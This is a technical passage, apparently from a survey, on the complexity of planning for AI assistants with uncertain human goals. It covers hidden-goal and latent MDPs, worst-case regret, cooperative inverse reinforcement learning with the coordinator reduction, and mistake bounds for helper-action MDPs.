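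Planning can still be hard when the transitions don't depend on θ, if the agent receives evidence. A small change to the construction shows this. Chance now sets the "for every" variables, and the person has a button that works only once. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 if the variable just set has made the person's clause true, and −1 otherwise. The transitions are now the same under every goal, and the person's best policy is clearly to press the button as soon as the reward would be 1. The assistant can still guarantee a reward of 1 only if the formula is true, so the problem remains PSPACE-hard even when the person is perfectly rational. It is also PSPACE-hard with no person if the agent sees its own rewards, because a random reward with mean zero can signal when the agent should press the button itself.

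These cases are as artificial as the original ones. The assistant learns something about the goal when it no longer has any use for the information.

### Three goals and thirty goals

Researchers in reinforcement learning study much the same problem as the latent MDP. Each episode takes place in one of M MDPs, drawn at random, that share the same states and actions, and the agent is not told which. A hidden-goal MDP takes this form once the planner treats the person's behaviour as part of the transitions. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier proofs that exact planning is PSPACE-hard here too, and that finding the best memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, is NP-hard. If rewards are never negative, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of the optimum. That guarantees half the optimum with two possible goals, but only a thirtieth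 with thirty, which is too little to be of much use.

An approximate planner can do much better when M is small. Point-based value iteration computes values at a finite set of beliefs and uses them for the beliefs in between. If no belief is further than ε from one in the set, Kwon and colleagues state that the resulting policy loses at most εH² over a horizon of H steps, and that the running time is of the order of

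ε^(−O(M)) × H × (number of states) × (number of actions).

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and the designer will accept a loss of 1 out of a possible 10. Then ε is 0.01. A grid of beliefs in whole percentages, which is roughly that fine, has 5,151 points for three goals and about 6 × 10²⁸ for thirty. A computer that handled a billion points per second would finish one pass over the grid in about five microseconds for three goals and nearly two trillion years for thirty. It would have to repeat the pass for every state and every step.

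A coarser grid doesn't help with thirty goals. A grid in steps of ten percent has only about 636 million points, but with ε = 0.1 the guarantee allows a loss of 10, which is all the reward available.

The difficulty depends on how many goals keep an appreciable probability. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a planner that drops a group of goals with total probability δ and plans optimally for the rest loses at most δ. An assistant with thirty possible goals, three of which have a combined probability of 99 percent, can plan for those three and lose at most 0.01. It should still keep the others in its belief, in case later evidence favours one of them.

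### Candidates that have to be learned from data

So far we have assumed that the planner knows every candidate reward function and its probability. A designer may instead have to learn these from data, for example from the records of a service whose users fall into a few unlabelled types. The relevant quantity is then the number of episodes the learner needs, which is separate from the amount of computation.

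*Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) studies the case in which the types differ only in their rewards. In a reward-mixing MDP, one of M reward functions is drawn at random at the start of each episode, and the agent sees the rewards it collects but not which function produced them.

An agent cannot learn a good plan from average rewards alone. Suppose half of a music service's users like both jazz and blues and the other half like neither. At a second service, half like only jazz and half like only blues. Each style pleases half of the users at both services, so the averages are identical. But after a user responds well to jazz, the first service should play blues and the second should not. To tell the services apart, the agent must see how the same user responds to both styles.

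For two equally likely reward functions with rewards of 0 or 1, let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities of a reward for a state–action pair x. Let p₊(x) be their average and p₋(x) half their difference. Then

E[reward at x × reward at y] − p₊(x) p₊(y) = p₋(x) p₋(y).

The learner can estimate the left side from episodes that visit both x and y. From enough of these products it can recover p₋ up to a sign, and combining p₋ with p₊ gives both reward functions. Since the learner needs data on pairs of state–action pairs, the number of episodes grows with S²A², where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Kwon and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds of this form.

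In *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) extended the method to M reward functions by using products of more than two rewards. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum after roughly

(poly(M, H) × SA)^d / ε² episodes, with d = min(2M − 1, H).

They also proved that some problems need at least (SA)^Ω(√M)/ε² episodes, so no method can solve every problem in a number of episodes polynomial in M. The gap between this lower bound and the upper bound is wide. With 10 states and 10 actions, SA is 100, and the power of SA in the upper bound is 10¹⁰ for three reward functions. For thirty, it is 10¹¹⁸ if episodes are long, but episodes of ten steps would limit it to 10²⁰. If each type's rewards are deterministic, the exponent falls to the order of log M.

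Learning is harder still when the transitions may also differ between types. For general latent MDPs, Kwon and colleagues proved a lower bound on the order of (SA)^M episodes, even if each candidate is deterministic. Their polynomial bounds apply only when the candidates behave differently enough for the agent to tell them apart.

None of these numbers measures planning time. An agent that already has the list of candidates and their probabilities needs no training episodes but still faces the PSPACE-hard planning problem. A learner with plenty of data must still solve the model it has estimated, and Kwon and colleagues assume that a planner is available for that step.

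### What a fixed hidden parameter makes easier

Over a short horizon, planning with a fixed hidden parameter is as hard as planning with a changing hidden state, but over an unlimited horizon it is easier. Researchers in formal verification study this setting as multi-environment MDPs, where the agent usually aims to reach a target or satisfy some other logical condition. The table compares three models, with entries taken from *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024), *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025), and *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026). EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

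| Question | Known MDP | One of several MDPs, fixed but hidden | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent earn at least K in a short horizon? | P | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Can it reach a target with probability 1? | P | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | P | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| What is the best probability, to within a small error? | P | PSPACE, if the input writes probabilities in unary | undecidable |

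Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the difference between the second and third questions with a deck of cards. If one card is missing, a player who keeps drawing, replacing and shuffling will eventually have seen the other 51 and can name the missing one. If one card is duplicated, the player can only guess that it is the card drawn most often, and more draws make the guess more likely to be right but never certain.

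A fixed parameter makes planning easier because the agent never has to reconsider a candidate it has eliminated. Once the agent observes something impossible under a candidate, that candidate stays ruled out, and an algorithm can call itself on the shorter list that remains. Bordais and Raskin use a related property, that the entropy of the belief (a measure of its uncertainty) does not increase. This is true on average, although a single observation can make the agent less sure. In their example, a player assigns probability 3/4 to one of two decks, draws a card that is more common in the other, and lowers the probability to 3/5.

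With a fixed number of candidates, the second and third questions take polynomial time. The fourth is NP-hard even with two candidates, according to Chatterjee and colleagues, at least when the permitted error can be extremely small.

### Planning for the worst candidate

All this assumes the agent has probabilities for its candidates. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that a planner may have several plausible models but no defensible probability distribution over them. They also argue that averaging over an arbitrary distribution can hide poor behaviour under one of the models. Such an agent can instead judge each policy by its worst case over the candidates.

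The agent can apply this idea to the reward itself or to regret, which is the reward lost relative to the best policy for the true objective. In the running example, a1 earns 10 under θ1 and −10 under θ2, a2 earns the reverse, and the safe action earns 3 under both. If the agent cannot ask, the safe action is best by both standards, because its worst-case reward is 3 and its worst-case regret is 7, compared with −10 and 20 for a1 or a2. Subtracting 100 from every reward under θ2 makes θ2 the worst case for every action, so an agent that maximizes its worst-case reward takes a2. The regrets do not change, so an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret still takes the safe action.

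Worst-case planning sometimes requires the agent to act at random. If the safe action were worth −1, tossing a coin between a1 and a2 would give an expected reward of 0 under either candidate, which no single action guarantees.

Both criteria take little computation to optimize when the list of candidate rewards is short and the agent does no learning. A policy's occupancy f(x, a) is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state x. Every occupancy satisfies a set of linear equations, and the policy's value under θ is the sum of f(x, a) r(x, a; θ) over all states and actions, written f·r(θ). A linear program can therefore find the policy with the largest t such that f·r(θ) ≥ t for every θ. To minimize worst-case regret, the planner first solves one MDP per candidate to get the optimal value V*(θ), then uses a linear program to find the policy with the smallest δ such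 that V*(θ) − f·r(θ) ≤ δ for every θ.

The difficulty starts when the designer describes the candidate reward functions by constraints, such as a range for each reward, instead of listing them. Maximizing the worst-case reward is still tractable. For problems where only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor showed in an early paper how to compute every efficient tradeoff between performance under the designer's best estimate and performance in the worst case. But Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that minimizing the worst-case regret is NP-hard.

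The two criteria differ because regret contains V*(r), the maximum of f·r over all policies. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the regret of a fixed policy is convex in r and is largest at a corner of the set of possible rewards. If 40 rewards can each vary within a range, there are 2⁴⁰ corners, about a trillion. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the corner where regret is largest.

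In return, the agent gets a guarantee that doesn't require a prior. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes the calculation as a game against an adversary that picks the reward function after seeing the policy. If a policy's worst-case regret is δ, no other policy could have beaten it by more than δ, whatever the true reward.

### Nondominated policies

The main exact method relies on the fact that an adversary never needs most policies. The adversary compares the agent's policy with the best one for the reward function it picks, so it needs only nondominated policies, which are those that are best for at least one possible reward function. If the set of rewards is convex, the agent can also build its own policy as a random mixture of nondominated ones. Given a complete list of nondominated policies, a linear program finds the mixture with the least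 worst-case regret.

Convexity matters for the second part. In the running example, the safe action is best for averages of θ1 and θ2 that give θ1 a weight between 0.35 and 0.65, but not for either one alone. A method that considered only θ1 and θ2 would therefore discard the action that minimizes regret.

The geometry resembles that of α-vectors, with rewards in place of beliefs. The value of each policy is a linear function of the reward, and each nondominated policy is best in its own region of the space of rewards. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier) finds these policies by repeatedly searching for a reward function under which a new policy beats every policy already on the list. Each search takes longer as the list grows. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) instead computes the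 boundaries of a policy's region and steps across each boundary into the neighbouring region. Its running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies, and it was orders of magnitude faster in the paper's experiments.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier write that this number is generally so large that it cancels the method's advantage. They instead keep a limited list of policies, adding and removing some as the agent questions a person about the reward. Each answer shrinks the set of possible rewards, so fewer policies remain relevant.

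### Percentiles and tail risk

A designer who has a belief about θ but worries about bad outcomes may want a criterion between the average and the worst case. One option is to maximize the reward that a policy achieves with at least, say, 90 percent probability under that belief. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* reports that some forms of this problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable.

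Normally distributed rewards are an easy case. If the reward vector has mean m and covariance matrix Σ, then f·r is also normal, and the value that it exceeds with 90 percent probability is

f·m − 1.28 √(f·Σf).

This is a concave function of f, so standard convex optimization finds the best policy in polynomial time. With a list of unrelated candidates, the planner instead has to choose which ones to give up on, subject to their total probability being at most 10 percent. The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the length of the list.

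Ignoring some candidates can also lead to bad decisions. In the running example, θ1 has probability 0.6. If the designer asks for the best reward achievable with 60 percent probability, the answer is a1, with a reward of 10, even though a1 loses 10 under θ2.

Conditional value at risk avoids this by averaging over the worst cases. For a fraction α, it is the average reward over the worst α of the belief, and the planner can maximize it by choosing f and a number c to maximize

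c − (1/α) Σ b(θ) max(0, c − f·r(θ)).

This is again a linear program, with one extra variable per candidate. At α = 1 it gives mean-reward planning, and as α approaches 0 it gives worst-case planning. Xu and Mannor proposed another compromise, minimizing a weighted sum of the mean and the variance of the regret. The mean is linear in f and the variance is a convex quadratic, so this problem is also convex when the means and covariances are known.

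All of these programs assume that the agent learns nothing about θ while it acts. If it does learn, its behaviour depends on what it observes, so a single occupancy f no longer describes the policy under every candidate θ, and the planner must again search over histories.

### The worst case when the agent can learn

For a single known model, *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that regret satisfies a Bellman equation in which each action adds the gap between its value and that of the best action. A planner cannot find the worst-case regret by taking the worst candidate at every step, because only one candidate can be true. If different candidates have the largest gap at different steps, the total would overstate the regret.

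Planning for the worst candidate is no harder, in terms of complexity classes, than planning for the average. Brice and colleagues proved that maximizing worst-case reward over a short horizon is PSPACE-complete, even when the agent also cannot see the state. With n candidates, each policy corresponds to a point whose n coordinates are its expected rewards under each candidate. Random mixtures of policies fill in the space between these points, and by a geometric argument, the agent never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies. An algorithm can explore these policies without storing their exponentially long descriptions. When the state is partly hidden, the complexity is the same whether the candidates differ in their rewards, transitions or starting states, because each version of the problem can be converted into the others.

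Worst-case planning is closely linked to Bayesian planning. Bordais and Raskin proved, for the logical objectives they study, that the best worst-case value equals the best value a Bayesian agent can achieve under the least favorable prior. The running example shows the same relation. If the agent cannot ask and gives θ1 probability p, its best expected reward is max(|20p − 10|, 3). The minimum over p is 3, which is the reward the safe action guarantees.

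Limiting the agent's memory usually makes planning easier, but here it can make planning harder. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even with only two candidate transition models. In the simplest construction, the agent makes one choice in each of n rounds. In round t, the first action incurs a penalty wₜ under one model, and the second incurs it under the other. A fixed list of choices therefore splits the numbers w₁, …, wₙ into two groups, and the worst-case penalty is the larger of the two sums. It equals half the total only if the groups have equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is a standard NP-complete problem. An agent with memory could avoid this difficulty because the outcome of the first round reveals which model is true. Li also proved hardness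 for randomized memoryless policies and showed that methods that improve a policy in small steps can get stuck at a suboptimal one.

Bovy and colleagues proved that the problem with limited memory is complete for the existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ. This is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

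A small example shows where the polynomials come from. An agent acts twice, choosing A or B each time, and sees nothing in between. Under one candidate objective it earns 1 for AA, and under the other it earns 1 for BB. If it can remember the result of a fair coin toss, it can use that toss to choose between AA and BB and earn 1/2 on average under either objective. Without memory it has to toss a separate coin each time. If it plays A with probability p on the first step and q on the second, it earns pq on average under one objective and (1 − p)(1 − q) under the other, and the most it can guarantee is 1/4. With more steps, the products get longer and the planner has to solve a system of polynomial inequalities.

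For agents that receive no observations, Bovy and colleagues found a sharp threshold in memory size. If there are n candidates and the agent has at least n memory states, it can remember which of its n plans it has drawn, and the problem is NP-complete. If the memory may be smaller than that by any fixed fraction, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete. With observations, n memory states are not enough to lower the complexity, because the agent may need its memory to keep track of what it has seen. In October 2026, Bovy and colleagues left open whether more memory would lower it.

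A person whose behaviour depends on θ is part of the assistant's transitions, so uncertainty about the human model raises the same questions as uncertainty about the dynamics. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) showed that when transitions are uncertain, even checking the worst-case regret of one given policy can be as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real numbers. The worst case lies at a corner of the uncertainty set when only rewards are uncertain, but it may lie in the interior, at an irrational value, when transitions are uncertain, because a policy can pass through the same uncertain transition many times.

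*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers a finite list of models, which may differ in their rewards as well as their transitions. It proposes that a designer compute a small portfolio of policies in advance and let the agent choose among them as evidence comes in. In the paper's example, an actuator has an unknown setting between 0 and 1, and the regret is roughly the squared distance between that setting and the one the agent is calibrated to. A single policy calibrated to 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/4. Three policies reduce this to 1/16, and five to 1/64, if the agent picks the right one.

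Finding the best portfolio of a given size is harder still in theory, although it remains within PSPACE. Engelen and colleagues therefore also give a heuristic that divides the possible models into cells, computes one policy per cell, and groups together policies whose regrets are similar across the cells. The heavy computation happens before deployment, and afterwards the agent only has to find out which of a few policies works best.

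## Turning an assistance game into a single-agent planning problem

So far the person has followed a fixed rule, which a planner can treat as part of the environment. But a person who knows that a robot is learning from them may act differently, for example by adding tomatoes first to make it obvious that they want soup. The robot should then read the tomatoes as a deliberate signal, so the person and the robot each have to plan with the other in mind.

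### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game for this situation, now usually called an assistance game or CIRL. It consists of:

- a set X of world states, which both players see
- a set of actions for each player, A_H for the human and A_R for the robot
- the probability T(x, h, a, x′) that human action h and robot action a lead from state x to x′
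- a set Θ of reward parameters and a reward r(x, h, a; θ), which both players receive
- a distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

At the start, only the human learns θ. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions at the same time, and then see each other's actions. Both players' policies can depend on the history of states and actions, but only the human's can also depend on θ. The history excludes rewards because they could reveal θ to the robot. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward, which is the best the two could do if they agreed on a strategy before the human learned θ.

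In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, while one of each is worth 1. But after seeing two staples the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while after seeing one of each it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the optimal pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at 1/2.

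Many algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour assume that the demonstrator acts as if no robot were watching. The example shows that a well-informed demonstrator has a reason to act differently.

### Why the general problem is so hard

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP because the two players share a reward but have different information. Solving Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

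The difficulty comes from private observations. Suppose each player privately sees one of two signals in every round. After ten rounds, a player could have any of 1,024 histories, and a policy must assign an action to each. With five actions, there are 5¹⁰²⁴ ways to do this for that round alone. The planner also can't choose the action for each history separately, because the best action after one history depends on what the partner would do after every history the partner might have seen.

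In an assistance game the only private information is θ, which the human learns once. After that, both players see everything that happens.

### The coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact to turn the game into a problem with one decision-maker, applying a general technique by Nayyar and colleagues. The technique introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action a and gives the human a rule δ, which assigns a human action to every possible θ. The human then takes the action assigned to the true θ. In the kitchen, the coordinator might tell the robot to add meat and tell the person to add tomatoes if they want soup and bread if they want a sandwich.

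The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |X| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each pair (x, θ). Its actions are the pairs (δ, a), and its observations are the human's actions. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

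The coordinator chose δ, so it knows what the human would do under each candidate objective. When it sees action h, it updates its belief simply by eliminating every θ for which δ(θ) ≠ h. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the history only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

The reduction depends on both players seeing the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) points out that earlier analyses made this assumption. If the person also sees things that the robot does not, their private information grows during the game. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher recalls working on a variant in which the robot had to track the beliefs the person formed from their own observations. Those beliefs had far more dimensions than the reward parameters in a typical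 assistance game, and finding the optimal robot policy was the first serious obstacle.

The coordinator has a small state space but a very large set of actions. A rule picks one of |A_H| actions for each of |Θ| objectives, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules and |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| actions in all. With 5 human actions, there are 9,765,625 rules for each robot action if there are 10 objectives, and about 95 trillion if there are 20.

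### Computing the human's best reply

Malik and colleagues' method avoids listing the rules. It builds conditional plans backwards from the last round, as exact POMDP solvers do, but each plan σ specifies only the robot's actions. Each plan consists of a robot action a and a further plan v(h, x′) for each human action h and next state x′.

When the planner evaluates σ, it has already computed the α-vectors of the later plans. It therefore knows how the robot would respond to anything the human does. The human knows θ, so the planner can compute the value of each human action under each θ:

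Q(x, h, σ; θ) = r(x, h, a; θ) + γ Σ T(x, h, a, x′) α(v(h, x′); x′, θ), with the sum over x′.

A rational human takes the action with the highest value, which gives the modified Bellman update:

α(σ; x, θ) = max over h of Q(x, h, σ; θ).

To see why this loses nothing, consider a coordinator that has settled on σ and is choosing a rule δ. Its expected reward is Σ b(θ) Q(x, δ(θ), σ; θ). Each term involves only the rule's entry for one θ, so the coordinator can choose the entries separately:

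max over δ of Σ b(θ) Q(x, δ(θ), σ; θ) = Σ b(θ) max over h of Q(x, h, σ; θ).

With 5 human actions and 10 goals, the planner computes 50 values instead of comparing 9,765,625 rules. The order of the steps matters because, if the planner picked the rule first and then worked out the robot's response from the updated belief, the best action for one goal would depend on the actions chosen for the others. For example, adding tomatoes is a good signal for soup only if people who want something else don't add them too.

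In the kitchen with two rounds and no discounting, one robot plan is to add meat, then add tomatoes if the person added tomatoes and bread otherwise. A person who wants soup gets 1 by starting with tomatoes and 0 by starting with anything else. A person who wants a sandwich gets 1 by starting with bread or by adding nothing, since either way the two can finish the sandwich in the second round. The plan's value is 1 under both objectives, so it is optimal at every belief. The planner found this by evaluating four actions for each of two meals, without listing the 16 rules.

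The calculation assumes that the person knows the robot's plan and plays their part in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human this way, although the solution might help in training people to be better teachers. The kitchen example has another perfect strategy, in which the person adds bread to signal soup and nothing to signal a sandwich, and the robot adds tomatoes after seeing bread. If a person who wants soup follows this strategy while the robot follows the earlier one, the person adds bread, the robot adds more bread, and they can no longer make soup.

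### People who make mistakes

The modified update can also handle a person who chooses imperfectly. The planner weights each action's value by the probability π_H(h | Q) that the person takes it and sums the results, instead of taking the maximum. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which this probability is proportional to exp(β Q), so a person with a higher β picks the best action more often. In the soup example, where one action is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, the person picks the right one 98 percent of the time if β is 5 and 48 percent of the time if β is 1.

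However, the proof that the method finds the optimal policy relies on the maximum and does not extend to this case in general. Suppose the person can take a right action worth 1 or a wrong one after which the robot can still salvage 0.5. With β = 5, the person makes the mistake 7.6 percent of the time, and the expected reward is 0.962. If the robot were committed to salvaging nothing, the mistake would be worth 0, the person would make it only 0.7 percent of the time, and the expected reward would rise to 0.993. A solver that works backwards and discards inferior plans never finds this commitment, because after the mistake, salvaging something is always better.

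### How much faster it is

Malik and colleagues compared exact value iteration with and without the modified update. They used a version of the kitchen with two ingredients, so each player had three actions, and varied the number of recipes.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
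| 4 | 243 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding a third recipe to two triples the number of actions the coordinator has but multiplies the standard method's running time by almost 90. A two-round plan specifies one action for the first round and one for each of three possible observations, so tripling the number of actions multiplies the number of plans by 3⁴, or 81. With four recipes, the standard method has about 3.5 billion such plans before the solver discards any, while the modified update has 81 plans for any number of recipes.

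For both methods, an extra ingredient increased the running time far more than an extra recipe did. When the kitchen had three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The update also helps approximate solvers. Given an hour of computation, standard point-based value iteration found a policy with a value of 0 in the five-ingredient kitchen, but the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients. Malik and colleagues also adapted POMCP, a tree-search method, with similar gains. The largest problem they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

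### What remains exponential

The modified update removes the factor |A_H|^|Θ| from each step, but the number of robot plans still grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds, as it does when the person follows a fixed rule. The update therefore removes most of the computation added by the person's planning, but not the computation added by partial observability.

If the person is perfectly rational, the coordinator reduction also allows an exact calculation that grows only linearly with the number of rounds. Each human action only eliminates candidate goals, so from a given starting state, the belief is always the original one restricted to the goals that remain. The planner can therefore work backwards over world states and sets of remaining goals, without α-vectors. Ten goals have 1,023 non-empty subsets. With 5 human actions, checking every rule for every subset takes about 60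 million evaluations per round for each world state and robot action. Thirty goals would raise that to about 2 × 10²³. The method also fails if the person makes random mistakes, because an action then shifts probabilities without eliminating any goals.

Neither calculation avoids the hardness results for large numbers of goals. Some restricted assistance games do have efficient algorithms, including the repeated games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), though the guarantee there is approximate.

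### When the human's policy is fixed

The simplest way to avoid planning for the human is to assume a policy π_H(h | x, θ) in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues call the result an assistance POMDP, and credit Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) with showing that finding the robot's best response is a single-agent problem. The person becomes part of the dynamics:

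P(x′, h | x, θ, a) = π_H(h | x, θ) T(x, h, a, x′).

This is essentially the hidden-goal problem from the previous section. The planner chooses only among the robot's |A_R| actions, and any POMDP method works without modification.

However, a human policy that depends only on the state and θ can rule out good teaching. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this form by citing an earlier result that some optimal human policy has it, but the result in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also lets the policy depend on the robot's belief. For example, a person with two buttons can identify one of four possible meals in two presses, using the second press to separate the two meals that the first left open. If nothing in the state records the first press, a person whose choice depends only on the state and θ cannot know that it is time for the second.

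Malik and colleagues compared the optimal pair with a person who ignores the robot and a robot that responds optimally to that person. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always prepared the right meal, while the other pair failed up to half of the time. In the optimal solution they describe, a person who wants a sandwich does nothing in the first round. Someone cooking alone would waste a turn by doing this, but here it lets the robot infer that the person doesn't want soup.

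Most of this gain came from the person's behaviour. In a further test with four recipes, a robot trained to expect a rational person acting alone still succeeded every time with a person who taught it. When the person acted alone, the success rate was 74 percent for a robot that expected teaching and 70 percent for one that correctly expected none. The robot's assumptions did matter when it was trained to expect a noisy person acting alone, since it then succeeded only 75 percent of the time with a person who taught.

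This suggests that a robot might do well with the fixed model, which takes less computation, if people teach of their own accord. A pilot study by the same researchers gives limited evidence on that. Twelve participants cooked with one robot trained to expect teaching and another trained to expect a person acting alone. Overall, the robot that expected teaching did only marginally better (p = 0.08), and the difference was clear only with five recipes, the largest number tested. Ten participants preferred that robot. Many said they behaved much the same way with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. But the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, and ten of the twelve had technical backgrounds.

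### Learning the reward first

A more drastic simplification separates learning from acting. One part of the system infers what the person wants, and another part then optimizes it. The first part can pass on a whole belief, but the second plans as if no further evidence will arrive, so the mean-reward theorem applies and it only has to solve one MDP. In the paperclip example, a robot that has narrowed θ to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1/3 acts as if θ were 1/6.

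Rohin Shah, the first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL. He and his colleagues proved that this two-stage arrangement is equivalent to a special kind of assistance problem, in which all communication happens before the robot acts. A robot that can mix communication and action has more options.

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose the crust takes an hour, and the filling and baking take another. Alice will be home in an hour and wants to eat an hour after that. A two-stage robot can guess the filling now, with a one in three chance of being right if the fillings are equally likely, or it can wait to ask her and serve the pie an hour late. A robot that accounts for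 what it will learn later makes the crust, asks Alice when she arrives, and finishes on time.

According to Shah, alternating between the two stages doesn't fix this, because the part that acts still plans as if it will learn nothing more.

Combining the stages also helps the robot decide what to ask. A system whose only task is to learn θ might ask Alice where she would want to hide if aliens invaded, since her answer is part of her preferences. A robot that plans ahead can tell that the answer is unlikely to affect its actions, so it can wait to ask until there are signs of an invasion. It can also learn while it helps. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl right away, whereas a two-stage system would watch her bake one pie and help with the next.

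These are advantages of optimal behaviour, and Shah said the paper did not address how to compute it. *Human-AI Collaboration* calls assistance games "extremely intractable" and says researchers usually split them into two problems. Most study the first, which is how a single agent can learn preferences from comparisons or demonstrations. The work it introduces studies the second, which is how an agent that already knows the reward can coordinate with a person.

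Shah distinguished what a system does from how it is trained, and said that training on human feedback could produce either of the two designs, a system that settles on a reward before acting or one that keeps learning while it helps.

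## Assistance problems with efficient solutions or guarantees

Faster algorithms make optimal assistance easier to compute, but with the modified Bellman update of Malik and colleagues, for example, the number of robot plans still grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds. Researchers have reduced the computation further by restricting the problem. An assistant needs very little lookahead if its wrong guesses do no harm, if each interaction lasts only one exchange, or if a single human action can reveal the goal.

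### When wrong help does no harm

Fern and colleagues defined helper-action MDPs to exclude the pathological features of their general hidden-goal problems. In those problems, the person could act so poorly that their actions revealed nothing about their goal, or could ignore useful help, and the assistant could leave the person worse off.

In a helper-action MDP, every action the person can take has a matching helper action. For instance, if the person can walk through a door, the assistant can open it first. In each round the assistant picks one helper action, and then the person acts. The person's goal determines which actions are acceptable in each state. If the assistant has helped with an acceptable action, the person takes it and the assistant earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the person picks an acceptable action and the assistant earns nothing. The help has no other effect on the world.

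Software that suggests folders when someone saves a file fits this description fairly well, because the person can still navigate to a different folder. Fern and Tadepalli also mention autocomplete and Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip". The model doesn't account for the disruption caused by unwanted suggestions.

Optimal planning is still PSPACE-complete. The proof works like the hidden-goal one, except that random events in the environment now set the "for every" variables. The person accepts every suggestion except the last, which they accept only if the clause that represents their goal is true. The assistant again learns about the goal too late, but in these problems it can lose at most the one unit of reward for the last suggestion. An assistant that settles for a small loss can therefore avoid the difficulty of planning optimally.

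### Ten mistakes for a thousand goals

An assistant that knew the goal would earn 1 in every round, so any other assistant's regret is the number of its suggestions that the person rejects. Fern and colleagues proved that a short-sighted policy keeps this number low. Under this policy, the assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done, along with their original probabilities. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of the listed goals for which that action is acceptable, and it suggests the action with the highest total.

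Suppose the assistant suggests action a and the person does b instead. The person would have accepted a if it suited their goal, so the assistant can rule out every goal under which a is acceptable. The remaining goals all make b acceptable. Their total probability cannot exceed that of the goals that made a acceptable, or the assistant would have suggested b. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total probability of the goals still under consideration.

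After n mistakes, the goals on the list have a total probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g is always among them, so P(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, which means

n ≤ log₂(1/P(g)).

Averaging over the possible goals gives an expected number of mistakes of at most Σ P(g) log₂(1/P(g)), the entropy of the goal distribution.

With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the episode lasts. If one goal has probability 1/2 and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the entropy is about 6 bits, so the assistant makes at most 6 mistakes on average. Fern and Tadepalli note that the person would have to convey this much information just to tell the assistant the goal, which takes ten yes-or-no answers when the 1,024 goals are equally likely.

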